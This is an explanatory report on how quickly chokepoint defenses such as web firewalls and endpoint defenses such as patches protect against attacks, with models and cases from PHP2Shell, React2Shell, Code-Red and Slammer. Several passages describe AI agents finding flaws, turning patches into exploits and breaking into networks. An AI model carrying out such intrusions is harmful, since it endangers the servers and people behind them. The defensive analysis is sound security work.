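# Chokepoint and endpoint defenses: how fast protection against AI threats can be deployed

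## What chokepoint and endpoint defenses are, and what sets their speed

When a new kind of attack appears, one organization can switch on protection for everybody who uses its service, or each owner can install protection separately. Both kinds of protection became available on October 21, 2026, after researchers found a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. About 70% of websites and web servers run on PHP, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026). The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without signing in. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, turned on a filter against such attacks for its customers at 03:02 UTC that day, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). The PHP project released corrected versions on the same date,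 but each server's operator had to install one before it protected that server.

Cloudflare's filter is a central defense, which an organization switches on at a chokepoint without any action by those it protects. A chokepoint is a point, run by one or a few organizations, that most instances of some activity must pass through. The corrected PHP is an endpoint defense, which takes effect one endpoint at a time, as each owner acts. An endpoint is the machine, device, organization or person that an attack finally reaches. Outside software, a company that makes DNA to order is a chokepoint because it can check every order before making it, while a person who learns to distrust a familiar voice on the phone is defending an endpoint.

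A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw, and an exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to break into a system. Cloudflare's filter is a web application firewall, which sits in front of a website, inspects requests and drops those that match known attacks. Cloudflare (2026) built the PHP rules to inspect the server's responses as well, so the filter may still stop leaked data from reaching the attacker.

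How much a filter protects depends on its coverage and its block rate. Coverage is the share of endpoints, orders or traffic that passes through the chokepoint. Block rate is the share of attacks passing through the chokepoint that the defense stops. Even the best filter doesn't protect a site whose traffic takes another route, and a site behind the filter is still exposed to attacks that the filter's rules don't detect.

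The PHP case is only limited evidence of the block rate. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 22 Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Blocking is one likely reason, but the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, also found the flaws harder to exploit than expected, so many of those attempts might have failed against an unfiltered server too.

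### Four steps from flaw to protection

Protecting a machine from a newly discovered flaw takes four steps: someone makes the defense, someone decides to use it, someone delivers it to where it has to work, and it takes effect there. A chokepoint greatly shortens the last three steps, but its effect on the first is less certain.

Making a filter rule can be easier than making a patch, because the rule only has to recognize an attack, while the patch has to correct the program without breaking what depends on it. PHP's maintainers had to produce four corrected versions, one for each branch they still support. But whoever writes the rule has to know about the flaw first. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP flaws to October 17. Cloudflare can protect all its customers at once, but it switched on its filter more than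 three days after those attempts, when it saw traffic aimed at the flaws.

Advance warning can close that gap, and chokepoints are well placed to get it. In July 2026 the security team of WordPress, the software behind many websites, told Cloudflare about two serious flaws before announcing them. Molteni, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*, give the time at which the rules went live for free and paying customers alike: 17:03 UTC on July 17. Nobody could have warned all the owners in the same way without also warning the attackers. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Economics*, makes this point about Linux, an operating system that runs inside air conditioners, televisions and cars. So many firms use it that its core developers may be unable to trust them all with news of a coming patch. A handful of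 chokepoint operators is a group small enough to keep a secret, at least for a few days. (For a dangerous AI capability the comparable head start is the adaptation buffer, the time between its first demonstration and its wide availability.)

Most of the difference in speed comes from the decision to deploy. Cloudflare decides once, while each site owner has to hear of the flaw, judge whether it matters, perhaps test the patch for side effects, and find a time when the site can go down. Owners do this on their own schedules, and some never hear of the flaw. Defaults matter even at a chokepoint. Cloudflare set the WordPress rules to block attacks by default, but if a customer had earlier set the firewall only to log suspicious requests, it would have kept logging them and letting them through.

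Delivery and effect follow the same pattern. A filter's operator sends a new rule to its own machines, and the rule applies to the next request. A patch has to reach every separate copy of the software. In the PHP case, the patch has to be applied to the PHP runtime, the part that processes requests, so updating every plug-in on a site would not have fixed the flaws. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* page, which follows the spread of the patches across the internet, lists no official release for PHP 8.1 and older, so owners running those versions had to get a fix from another vendor or move to a newer version.

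Whether a defense works at a chokepoint or an endpoint depends on who has to act after the flaw becomes known. Patches, like filters, can be deployed centrally. A software maker with a working update channel runs a chokepoint, even though the patch is installed on the endpoint. In July, for example, WordPress forced automatic updates onto affected sites, so most owners did not have to act.

Chokepoint defenses also require owners to act, but before an attack. Every site behind Cloudflare's filter was there because somebody had already routed its traffic through Cloudflare, possibly to make the pages load faster. Coverage depends on these past decisions, so it is hard to raise quickly. Signing up owners during an attack brings back the delay of many people each having to hear the news and act.

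A single time describes the deployment of a central defense fairly well. Each owner deploys an endpoint defense at a different time, so the usual summary is the patching half-life, the time in which half of the still-vulnerable systems are fixed. Unlike a patch, a filter leaves the flaw in place, which is why Molteni and colleagues call their own rules "not a substitute for patching".

### Why many defenders do worse than few

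Owners are slow partly because of their incentives. Anderson compares insecure machines to air pollution because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the problem with a story about Anarchia, an island where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall, so the sea comes in through the laziest family's section. He contrasted the island with a city under missile attack, which is safe if its single best defensive shot hits.

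Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, carried the idea over to computer systems and put it into formulas. Two agents spend efforts x₁ and x₂ on keeping a system working. It works with probability P(F(x₁, x₂)), where P rises with F, but by less and less. Agent i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays a cost kᵢ for each unit of effort, so the agent's expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − kᵢxᵢ. The function F turns the separate efforts into one level of protection, and Varian considers three forms of it:

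- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂. A wall is as strong as all its builders' work put together.
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂). The lowest stretch of the wall decides.
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂). There are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

An agent working alone would add effort until the benefit of another unit equaled its cost, where vᵢP′(x) = kᵢ. The higher its ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/kᵢ, the more effort it would make before stopping. With total effort or best shot, the agent with the higher ratio makes all the effort and the other free-rides. With the weakest link, effort beyond the other agent's is wasted, so each matches the other up to the point where it would have stopped alone. The best outcome they can settle on is the level at which the agent with the lower ratio would stop alone, but they can also settle on any lower level, including no effort.

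If all agents value the system equally (vᵢ = 1) but have different costs of effort, the outcome satisfies P′(F) = the lowest cost in the group with total effort, and P′(F) = the highest cost with the weakest link. Each new agent may have a lower or higher cost than anyone so far, so as the group grows, a total-effort system becomes more reliable and a weakest-link system becomes less reliable.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F) and each agent's cost is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Reliability is then 1 minus the lowest cost in the total-effort case and 1 minus the highest cost in the weakest-link case. With n agents, average reliability is n/(n + 1) for total effort and 1/(n + 1) for the weakest link. Both averages are 50% with one agent, but they are 90% and 10% with nine agents, and 99% and 1% with ninety-nine.

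In Varian's model, weakest-link systems become less reliable as agents join only if the agents differ. Anderson states this result without the condition. If the agents are identical, reliability in the model stays the same however many there are. But the model leaves out chance, which can make a larger group less reliable even when its members are identical. If each of 100 identical owners independently has a 99% chance of patching in time, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

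Which of these cases describes patching depends on the systems being patched. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) extends the three forms to any number of players and gives an example of each. File sharing is total effort, because many computers together supply the download speed. Redundant routes across the internet are best shot, because an attacker has to shut down every one of them. An organization's internal network is a weakest link, because one weak password or one infected computer can let an attacker into the rest. A million unrelated websites do not fit the weakest-link description very well, because breaking into one does not open the others and the damage adds up site by site. Anderson cites work by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore on situations like this, where a defense benefits only the person who uses it and attackers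 take whatever is easy to reach. Protection across websites is therefore best measured by how many are still exposed, while for an office network or a company's suppliers the least protected one may matter most.

A chokepoint lets one operator set a minimum level of protection that would otherwise depend on, say, a million separate owners. Suppose the operator of a filter puts in effort y. An attack on endpoint i then has to get past both the filter and the owner's own precautions, xᵢ, so in a rough extension of Varian's notation, protection there is max(xᵢ, y). If the group as a whole is a weakest link, its protection is the smallest of these values, which can't be lower than y however little the laziest owner does. This holds only if the filter covers every endpoint, because the group's protection can otherwise fall to the effort of a single owner outside it. In a true weakest-link system,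 a filter with 95% coverage may therefore be worth very little against an attacker who can search for the other 5%.

Anderson's historical example of such an arrangement is medieval Venice, which was in constant danger of flooding. Its merchant families elected a Doge with near-dictatorial powers over flood defense. The modern counterparts are mostly companies. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the defender and the target of an attack can be different, and that large firms do much of the work of stopping attacks by monitoring their clients and repairing the software everyone else uses.

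A defense run by only a few agents can still get too little effort. In Varian's total-effort model, even the agent who does all the work does too little, because it counts only its own benefit. A filter operator that thinks only of its fees is in the same position. But the incentives of a few agents are easier to correct. Varian shows that in the total-effort case it is enough to fine one party, the one that can prevent failure most cheaply, by the amount that a failure costs the others. The weakest-link case needs a standard of care that a court can hold each party to, and holding a million server owners to a standard is harder than fining one company.

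### How many days a filter is worth

A simple model puts the two kinds of defense on one scale. Suppose that a patch and a filter both become available on day 0. Patching has half-life h, so after t days the share of servers still without the patch is 2^(−t/h). The filter has coverage c and block rate b, so it stops a share cb of the attacks on a randomly chosen server. The share still exposed at time t is then

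(1 − cb) · 2^(−t/h).

A server behind a filter that stops nine attacks in ten counts here as a tenth of an exposed server. This is fair if attackers try each server about once, but it overstates the filter's protection if they keep trying new variations.

Patching alone would eventually reach the level that the filter gives on day 0. The time it would need is the d for which 2^(−d/h) = 1 − cb, which gives

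d = h · log₂(1/(1 − cb)).

In an invented example, there are a million vulnerable servers, patching has a half-life of 20 days, and a filter has coverage of 0.5 and a block rate of 0.9. On day 1, patching alone leaves about 966,000 servers exposed, and adding the filter reduces that to about 531,000. The filter's gain is equivalent to 20 · log₂(1/0.55), or about 17 days of patching. The table keeps the 20-day half-life and varies the filter.

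| Coverage (c) | Block rate (b) | Days of patching gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 48 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 113 |

With half of the servers covered, even a perfect filter gains exactly one half-life. Perfecting the rule raises the gain from 17 days to 20, while raising coverage to 0.9 instead raises it to 48. The gain is also proportional to the patching half-life, h. If owners patched with a half-life of two days, the same filter would gain them less than two days, so filters help most where patching is slowest.

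The model leaves out servers that never get a patch. If a fifth of the million servers run versions that have no patch, patching alone never brings the number exposed below 200,000. Adding the filter lowers that to the equivalent of 110,000.

A less obvious assumption is that servers behind the filter are patched at the same speed as the rest. This may well be false, because a company with a security team is likely both to patch quickly and to have a firewall, while a forgotten server gets neither prompt patches nor a firewall. If half of the servers are patched with a half-life of 10 days and the other half with a half-life of 40 days, patching alone leaves about 281,000 exposed after 40 days. A filter with a block rate of 0.9 that covers half of each group cuts this to about 155,000. If the filter instead covers all of the fast patchers and none of the slow ones, 253,000 remain exposed.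 Coverage is 0.5 in both cases, and on day 1 the results are almost the same (527,000 and 538,000). They differ by day 40 because, in the second case, nearly all the servers still unpatched are slow ones that the filter doesn't cover.

If the filter instead covers all of the slow patchers and none of the fast ones, only about 56,000 servers remain exposed on day 40. Free protection that is on by default, like the protection Cloudflare gave the smallest WordPress sites, brings coverage closer to this case, provided that the neglected sites are already behind the filter.

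The formula counts time from the patch's release, but attackers often start earlier. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, a week before the patch. AI shortens the work further. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents started with a rough idea of what a flaw was about and found it before the public patch. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found a tool that uses AI to turn patches into exploits. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which a few hundred AI agents went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in under four hours, using flaws that had been public for four days.

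Until a patch exists, the patching term in the formula stays at 1, however diligent the owners are. In the invented example, a million servers are exposed without the filter and the equivalent of 550,000 with it. During that time, an owner outside the filter can do little except take the server offline, as banks in Japan did during the PHP scare.

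## Filtering a worm at large internet providers or at customer networks

The formula for the days a filter gains assumes a fixed number of attacks. This assumption fails for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, because each infected machine starts attacking others. Gaps in a filter's coverage therefore do more damage.

### Code-Red and the owners who had to patch

The Code-Red worm of July 2001 used a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch on June 26. On July 19, 23 days later, a new version began spreading through randomly chosen internet addresses, and each infected machine tried about 11 a second. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours. At its peak the worm infected about 2,000 machines a minute.

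Owners then had until August 1 to install the available patch, because the worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. News outlets covered its expected return widely. From July 24 the researchers probed 10,000 of the infected addresses every day to see how many had the patch. In the last week of July the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day. The patched share went from 32% to 64% only after the worm came back on August 1. By mid-August owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 13% of those in China. Some owners may not have known they had anything to patch. The number of active infected machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

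*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that it took sixteen days for most machines to be rid of the flaw, and that thousands still had it after six weeks. During the outbreak, some internet providers temporarily blocked port 80, which web servers use, and warned customers whose machines were spreading the worm. This protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm.

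### Filters on a map of the internet

Could a coordinated filter have stopped it? Moore and colleagues simulated one, using an equation that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. If i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i),

where the contact rate β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches in a unit of time. A new infection needs a machine that has the worm (i) and a machine that doesn't (1 − i). The solution is

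i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T))),

where T is the time at which half of the machines have the worm. Growth is exponential at first and levels off as more of the probes land on machines that already have it.

There are 2³² possible addresses, so a random probe reaches one of N vulnerable machines with probability N/2³². An infected machine sending r probes a second finds vulnerable machines at a rate of β = rN/2³² per second. With the simulation's 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second, β is about 3 an hour, so each infected machine finds another about every 20 minutes, and the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes.

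The first simulations put a filter on every uninfected machine. An address blacklist drops all traffic from machines identified as infected. A content filter drops traffic that contains the worm's signature, a string of data that identifies the worm. A filter counted as fully effective if it kept infection to 1% after 24 hours in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks. The blacklist met this standard if it reacted within 20 minutes, and the content filter if it reacted within two hours.

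The blacklist's time limit matches the 20 minutes an infected machine needs to find its next victim. With a slower list, each infected machine infects more than one other before the list blocks it, so the outbreak keeps growing. A content filter can take longer to deploy because one signature stops every later copy of the worm, whichever machine sends it.

Because filters could not be expected everywhere, Moore and colleagues then modeled the worm's spread on a map of the real internet. The map is made up of autonomous systems, which are networks that exchange traffic with one another and are each run by one organization, such as an internet provider or a university. A routing table from the day of the outbreak listed 11,582 of them. The researchers located 338,652 of the machines that Code-Red had infected, in 6,378 of these systems, and assumed that traffic between any two machines takes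 the shortest route. They gave the content filter a reaction time of two hours and compared two ways of deploying it.

Even when customers in 75% of autonomous systems filtered the traffic entering and leaving their networks, the worm reached over 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 20 largest providers instead filtered everything that crossed their networks, including traffic that was only passing through, the worm reached a minority of machines. With the 40 largest providers filtering, it reached under 5%.

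The two deployments cover very different shares of the paths that the worm can take:

| Who filters | Paths between systems covered | Paths between vulnerable machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in 50% of systems | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Customers in 75% of systems | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| 10 largest providers | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| 40 largest providers | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| 100 largest providers | 99.7% | 98.9% |
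| All systems | 100.0% | 99.3% |

A customer's filter protects only that customer. Machines in the unfiltered quarter of systems can keep infecting each other, and a day is long enough for the worm to reach nearly all of them, which is probably why the result is a little over 25%. A large provider's filter also protects people who aren't its customers, because their traffic crosses its network.

A rough calculation shows why 40 providers are enough for Code-Red. After two hours the worm has reached about 1% of machines. If 1.8% of the paths between machines stay open, the contact rate falls to 1.8% of its earlier value, about 0.05 an hour. The share of machines infected then roughly triples, to about 3%, over the remaining 22 hours.

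Faster worms are much harder to contain. When Moore and colleagues raised the rate tenfold, to 100 probes a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infection below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because a few paths stayed open. They write that 0.3% of the paths between machines were open, but in their table 0.3% is the share between systems, and the share between machines is 1.1%. At this speed, one infected machine would become about 8 in a day with 0.3% of paths open, and about 1,800 with 1.1% open.

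Even 1,800 machines is far below 18% of the vulnerable machines, or about 61,000. The location of the open paths probably explains the rest of the gap. When every system filters, 0.7% of the paths between machines stay open, presumably because they link two machines inside the same system and never cross a filter. If one provider's network held 5% of the vulnerable machines, or about 17,000, the fast worm could infect most of them in about nine hours once it got in, without leaving that network.

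A filter that covered 98.9% of websites would leave 1.1% unprotected from separate attacks, but similar coverage against a fast worm leaves 18% infected. Covering the right paths matters more than having many participants. If customers in half of the systems filter, more than 5,000 systems take part, yet they can hold infections to 1% only if the worm sends no more than 2 probes a second. The 100 largest providers can hold infections to the same level against a worm that sends up to 30 probes a second.

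The Slammer worm tested filtering in practice in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. (The paper gives Code-Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, so the simulated worm was faster than the real Code-Red.) Slammer was nearly ideal for filtering because it had a simple signature and used a port that carried little other important traffic. Many sites were blocking it within an hour. The filters saved bandwidth but did nothing to limit the spread, which was almost complete before the first filters were in place.

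Slammer sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second from each infected machine, and about 75,000 machines were vulnerable. This gives the same β as about 830 probes a second with Code-Red's 360,000 vulnerable machines. In the earlier simulation, even a universal content filter had only two minutes to react at 1,000 probes a second. People deciding by phone and email can't act that fast, so a central defense against such a worm has to be automatic.

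### When the worm changes its code or encrypts its traffic

The two-hour limit assumes that every copy of the worm has the same signature, but a polymorphic worm rewrites its code as it spreads. Moore and colleagues note that in the extreme case each infected machine would need its own signature, and a content filter would then do no better than a blacklist. For a worm like Code-Red, that would cut the time available from two hours to 20 minutes.

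Varied code is now common in malware generally. SecurityBrief's *WatchGuard warns of surge in evasive, encrypted malware* (2026) reports that 23% of the malware detected by the security company WatchGuard in the second half of 2025 got past signature-based detection. WatchGuard sells alternatives to signature-based detection, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the figure also leaves out any malware that all of its products missed.

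Encryption is a bigger problem for internet providers, because a provider that carries an encrypted connection can't search it for a signature. Google reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. WatchGuard's *Q2 2025 Internet Security Report* (2025) found that 70% of malware arrived over encrypted connections. The 2003 result that a few dozen providers can stop a worm by its content therefore no longer holds for most web traffic. A web firewall can still read encrypted requests, because the site's owner lets it decrypt them.

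Providers can still see addresses, ports and the pattern of connections. Blocking a port worked against Slammer, but blocking the one that carries encrypted web pages would cut customers off from most of the web. Blacklists work poorly when addresses change. During two weeks of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code-Red, but never more than about 143,000 at once, largely because providers kept giving the same machines new addresses. A blacklist would have missed infected machines after their addresses changed, and it would have blocked whoever got the old addresses.

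Limiting how fast a machine can contact new addresses requires no signature of the worm. Moore and colleagues cite Matthew Williamson's work on this method, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine used it, though the worm would still spread exponentially. Because the limit has to be deployed on each machine, it is an endpoint defense.

### Quarantining infected computers

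A provider can also cut off the infected customer. In October 2010 Scott Charney, head of Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, proposed treating infected computers as a public health problem and checking a device's health before giving it full internet access. According to Claburn's *RSA* (2011), computers would have to show their provider signed evidence that they were free of malware.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert then at British Telecom, replied in *Internet Quarantines* (2010) that a quarantine works under four conditions: the infection is easy to recognize, the separation holds, only a minority needs isolating, and the benefits exceed the costs. University networks already met these conditions. Malware writers had not bothered to build in ways around quarantines while quarantines were rare, but Schneier expected them to start if the whole internet used them. An anonymous reader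 quoted on his blog, Schneier on Security, added that a quarantine has to isolate each infected computer before it infects, on average, one other, a condition that matches the 20-minute limit on blacklists. In a comment on the essay, Roland Dobbins, formerly of the network equipment maker Cisco, pointed out that malware controlling a computer can misreport the computer's health. He favored judging machines by their behavior on the network, as the American provider Qwest had done since 2006.

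Schneier thought the idea was worth considering, but he had other objections. Someone would have to decide how much infection justifies cutting a person off, and someone independent would have to hear appeals. Film and music companies would want to use the same tool against piracy, and he called it "an enforcement mechanism just begging to be used." Some people also depend on the internet for their only phone service or for a medical device.

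Charney (2011), in *Advancing the Idea of Collective Action to Improve Internet Security and Privacy*, accepted several of these points. He agreed that cutting people off completely could block emergency calls, and wanted contracts and laws to limit the checks to device health. He also argued that known infections should be treated even if some new malware goes unrecognized. But he dropped the proposed role for internet providers. MarkJ (2011), in *Microsoft Tells Broadband ISPs NOT to Ban Malware Infected PCs*, quotes him on the "many flaws with that model." In the new version, each user, rather than a few providers, would decide whether to show evidence of their computer's health directly to websites such as their bank's.

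Some providers quarantined customers with infected devices. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured how well this worked at a European provider with several million customers. The study followed 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, malware that spreads among connected devices such as cameras. The provider restricted quarantined customers to 41 websites and showed them instructions for cleaning up. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined infections were gone. But 58–74% of infections also disappeared among customers who got no notice, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai, so quarantine itself added 18 to 34 percentage points. Emails alone had no observable effect.

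The main weakness was coverage. The provider acted on daily reports from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, but these reports listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' monitoring found each day. A daily list is also far too slow to contain a worm like Code-Red, though it can help clean up afterwards. Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers will adopt quarantines, because they have little incentive to. Much of the benefit goes to people outside their networks, a problem that Anderson compares to air pollution. The provider in the study didn't quarantine customers of its cheaper brand.

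### Fast attacks and varied attacks

AI could make attacks faster and more varied. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the speed is nothing new and that ordinary precautions already deal with it. Slammer and WannaCry spread without human direction long before today's AI. Attackers still mostly work by hand when they move through a company's network after the first break-in, often by collecting passwords that administrators have left on ordinary computers. Hutchins cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine or gain higher privileges, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. A company that needs 30 minutes to lock accounts and isolate machines would be too late to stop the average intruder from doing this, even if AI analyzed the alert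 instantly.

Hutchins therefore recommends defenses that don't depend on a person reacting. Firewall rules can stop office computers from connecting to each other, since most have no need to. Windows can keep stored passwords where an intruder can't read them and give every machine a different administrator password. Software can isolate a machine automatically when someone tries to steal passwords from it. These measures act as a chokepoint inside a company's network, but each company has to set them up itself.

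Hutchins's evidence that AI attackers are weak is less convincing. He cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which the model Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending it. That is a high rate for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The model's results were also still improving as its budget grew. Hutchins calls AI-automated attacks extremely rare, but the campaign of a few hundred agents that Ezra and Zhang describe shows that they happen. His advice about defenses doesn't depend on either claim.

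Variety is the subject of Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. When a worm attacks one target many times, the attempts usually all fail or all succeed, because they are copies. AI agents could make each attempt different. Suppose that a target has n layers of defense and an attempt gets past each with probability p. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past them all is

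L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

When L is small, N ≈ L/pⁿ, so the number of attempts that a target can withstand grows exponentially with its number of layers. In Lohn's example, ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time hold the risk from five attempts to about 0.1%. Withstanding five million attempts at the same risk would take 27 layers. That is a modest increase for a millionfold rise in attacks, but few owners have 17 more layers to add. Lohn notes that an exposed web service may have only a firewall and a check on its inputs. If two such layers each failed 43% of the time, at least one of five attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

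Speed matters in a second version of the model, where layers only delay intruders until someone finds them. If defenders detect intruders at rate λ and each layer takes time τ to break, an intruder gets through n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). With λτ = 1 and ten layers, that probability is about 0.005%. If attackers break each layer twice as fast and the detection rate stays the same, it rises to about 0.7%, nearly 150 times as high.

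Lohn also considers attackers who remember how they broke each layer. In his example, 100,000 of them face 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break, and defenders notice 5% of attempts. The chance of any breach is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate would cut that chance to around one in a hundred million, while halving the rate would make a breach nearly certain. He also assumes that defenders remove an intruder and repair every layer as soon as they notice the attack, but Hutchins describes companies that take days to act on an alert, or that clean one machine and leave the stolen password working.

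The layers also have to fail independently. If one administrator password opens ten machines, the barriers between those machines count as a single layer. A filter at a chokepoint adds a layer to every target behind it, which few owners could arrange for themselves. But if the filter stops nine in ten independent attempts, a tenfold increase in attempts gets as many through, on average, as before the filter was added. Any further protection has to come from the layers behind it.

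## Web firewalls and server patches after the React2Shell flaw of December 2025

For a website, the layer behind the filter is the software on its server. In December 2025, a flaw in React, free software that many websites use to build their pages, tested both layers. Cloudflare had a filter running before the flaw became public, but attackers were still stealing passwords from unpatched servers in November 2026.

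### What the flaw allowed and who had to fix it

A website that uses React can run partly in the visitor's browser and partly on the site's server. When the browser needs the server to run a function, React turns the call into a web request, and React on the server turns the request back into a function call. According to React (2025), the server did this second step unsafely. Anyone could run their own code on the server by sending one specially written request, without signing in. Even sites whose developers had written no functions for browsers to call could be vulnerable if they supported React's server components. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, was nicknamed React2Shell and scored 10 out of 10 for severity.

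The React team could publish a patch, but each site's developers had to install it by changing the version their program used, rebuilding the program and putting the new build online. Many developers use React through a framework, a ready-made base for websites, such as Next.js, which the hosting company Vercel maintains. Next.js needed a different corrected version for each of seven release lines. It also contains its own copy of React. Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, warns in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many tools for checking a program's components therefore don't recognize Next.js as vulnerable. Developers who relied on such a tool could leave their sites unpatched.

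### A filter before the announcement

Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw privately to Meta, the company that created React, on November 29. By December 1 the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies on temporary protection. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* describes how Vercel's chief technology officer, Talha Tariq, directly contacted security leaders at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. Cloudflare (2025) switched on a rule against the attack at 17:00 UTC on December 2, and saw no attempts to use the flaw before the announcement the next day.

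Cloudflare also took care not to reveal the flaw through the rule. *WAF Release* (2025), its public log of rule changes, shows that the rule's description first mentioned React on December 3, when the flaw was already public, while the detection stayed the same.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 29 | Davidson reports the flaw to Meta |
| November 30 | Meta's security researchers confirm it |
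| December 1 | The React team has a fix and briefs hosting companies |
| December 2, 17:00 UTC | Cloudflare's rule goes live |
| December 3 | The React team announces the flaw and releases the patch; the first attempted attacks follow within hours |
| December 4 | Working exploit code circulates publicly |
| December 5, 08:47 UTC | A change at Cloudflare causes an outage |
| December 10 | Cloudflare adds a second rule for variants of the attack |

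Cloudflare had a head start that it lacked with the PHP flaws, because Davidson reported the React flaw privately and the few companies that heard of it kept it secret. That head start depended heavily on whom Tariq happened to know. A filter operator that nobody thinks to contact gets no head start, and Tariq told CyberScoop that the industry needs a more lasting way to coordinate.

Attackers also needed some time. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement, some from addresses linked to hacking groups in Asia. Many of these early attempts probably would have failed. Davidson warned on December 4 that the supposed exploits then circulating only worked on sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. A genuine exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the announcement.

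That fits the observations in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers monitored two blocks of unused internet addresses, which answered incoming connections and recorded what arrived. The first real exploit reached these addresses at 00:25 UTC on December 5, so an owner who patched within a day of the announcement was probably in time.

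### How one rule covers every customer

Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of each request in memory and compares it with a set of rules before passing the request on to the site. Each rule has a filter that picks out certain requests and an action, such as blocking them or only logging them. React's requests have the same format on every site, so the same rule can detect the attack on all of them. Cloudflare doesn't need to know which sites use React or which version they run.

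A new security rule reaches 90% of the servers on Cloudflare's network within seconds, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025).

Cloudflare added the React rule to both its free and paid rulesets and set it to block matching requests. The free ruleset was on by default, so customers on the free plan got the rule without doing anything. Paying customers had to make sure their ruleset was enabled, since they got no protection from it otherwise.

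From December 3 to December 11, the rules matched 582 million requests, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. This count is a poor measure of the harm prevented. The most common tool among the senders identified itself as Assetnote, a scanner that Davidson praises for finding unpatched sites, though attackers can copy such labels. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) likewise found that most successful exploits came from professional security testers. The count also leaves out attacks the rules failed to recognize, so it can't give a block rate.

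### Variants that the rules missed

Better evidence on the block rate comes from Vercel, which ran its own filter and offered $50,000 for each verified way around it. More than 116 researchers took part, and Vercel paid $1 million for 20 different techniques. Cloudflare added its second rule on December 10 because variants could get past the first one. *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise had counted more than 70,000 distinct versions of the attack within about a month, which suggests that attackers were trying to evade filters that look for known patterns.

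A variant that gets past a shared filter works against every vulnerable site behind it. But once somebody reports the variant, one update to the filter blocks it for all of them, which is what Vercel was paying for. Tariq called it the "best million dollars spent." CyberScoop links the program to more than 6 million blocked attempts against vulnerable versions of Next.js, though the original rules would presumably have stopped many of those. Nobody knows how many of the 20 techniques attackers had already found.

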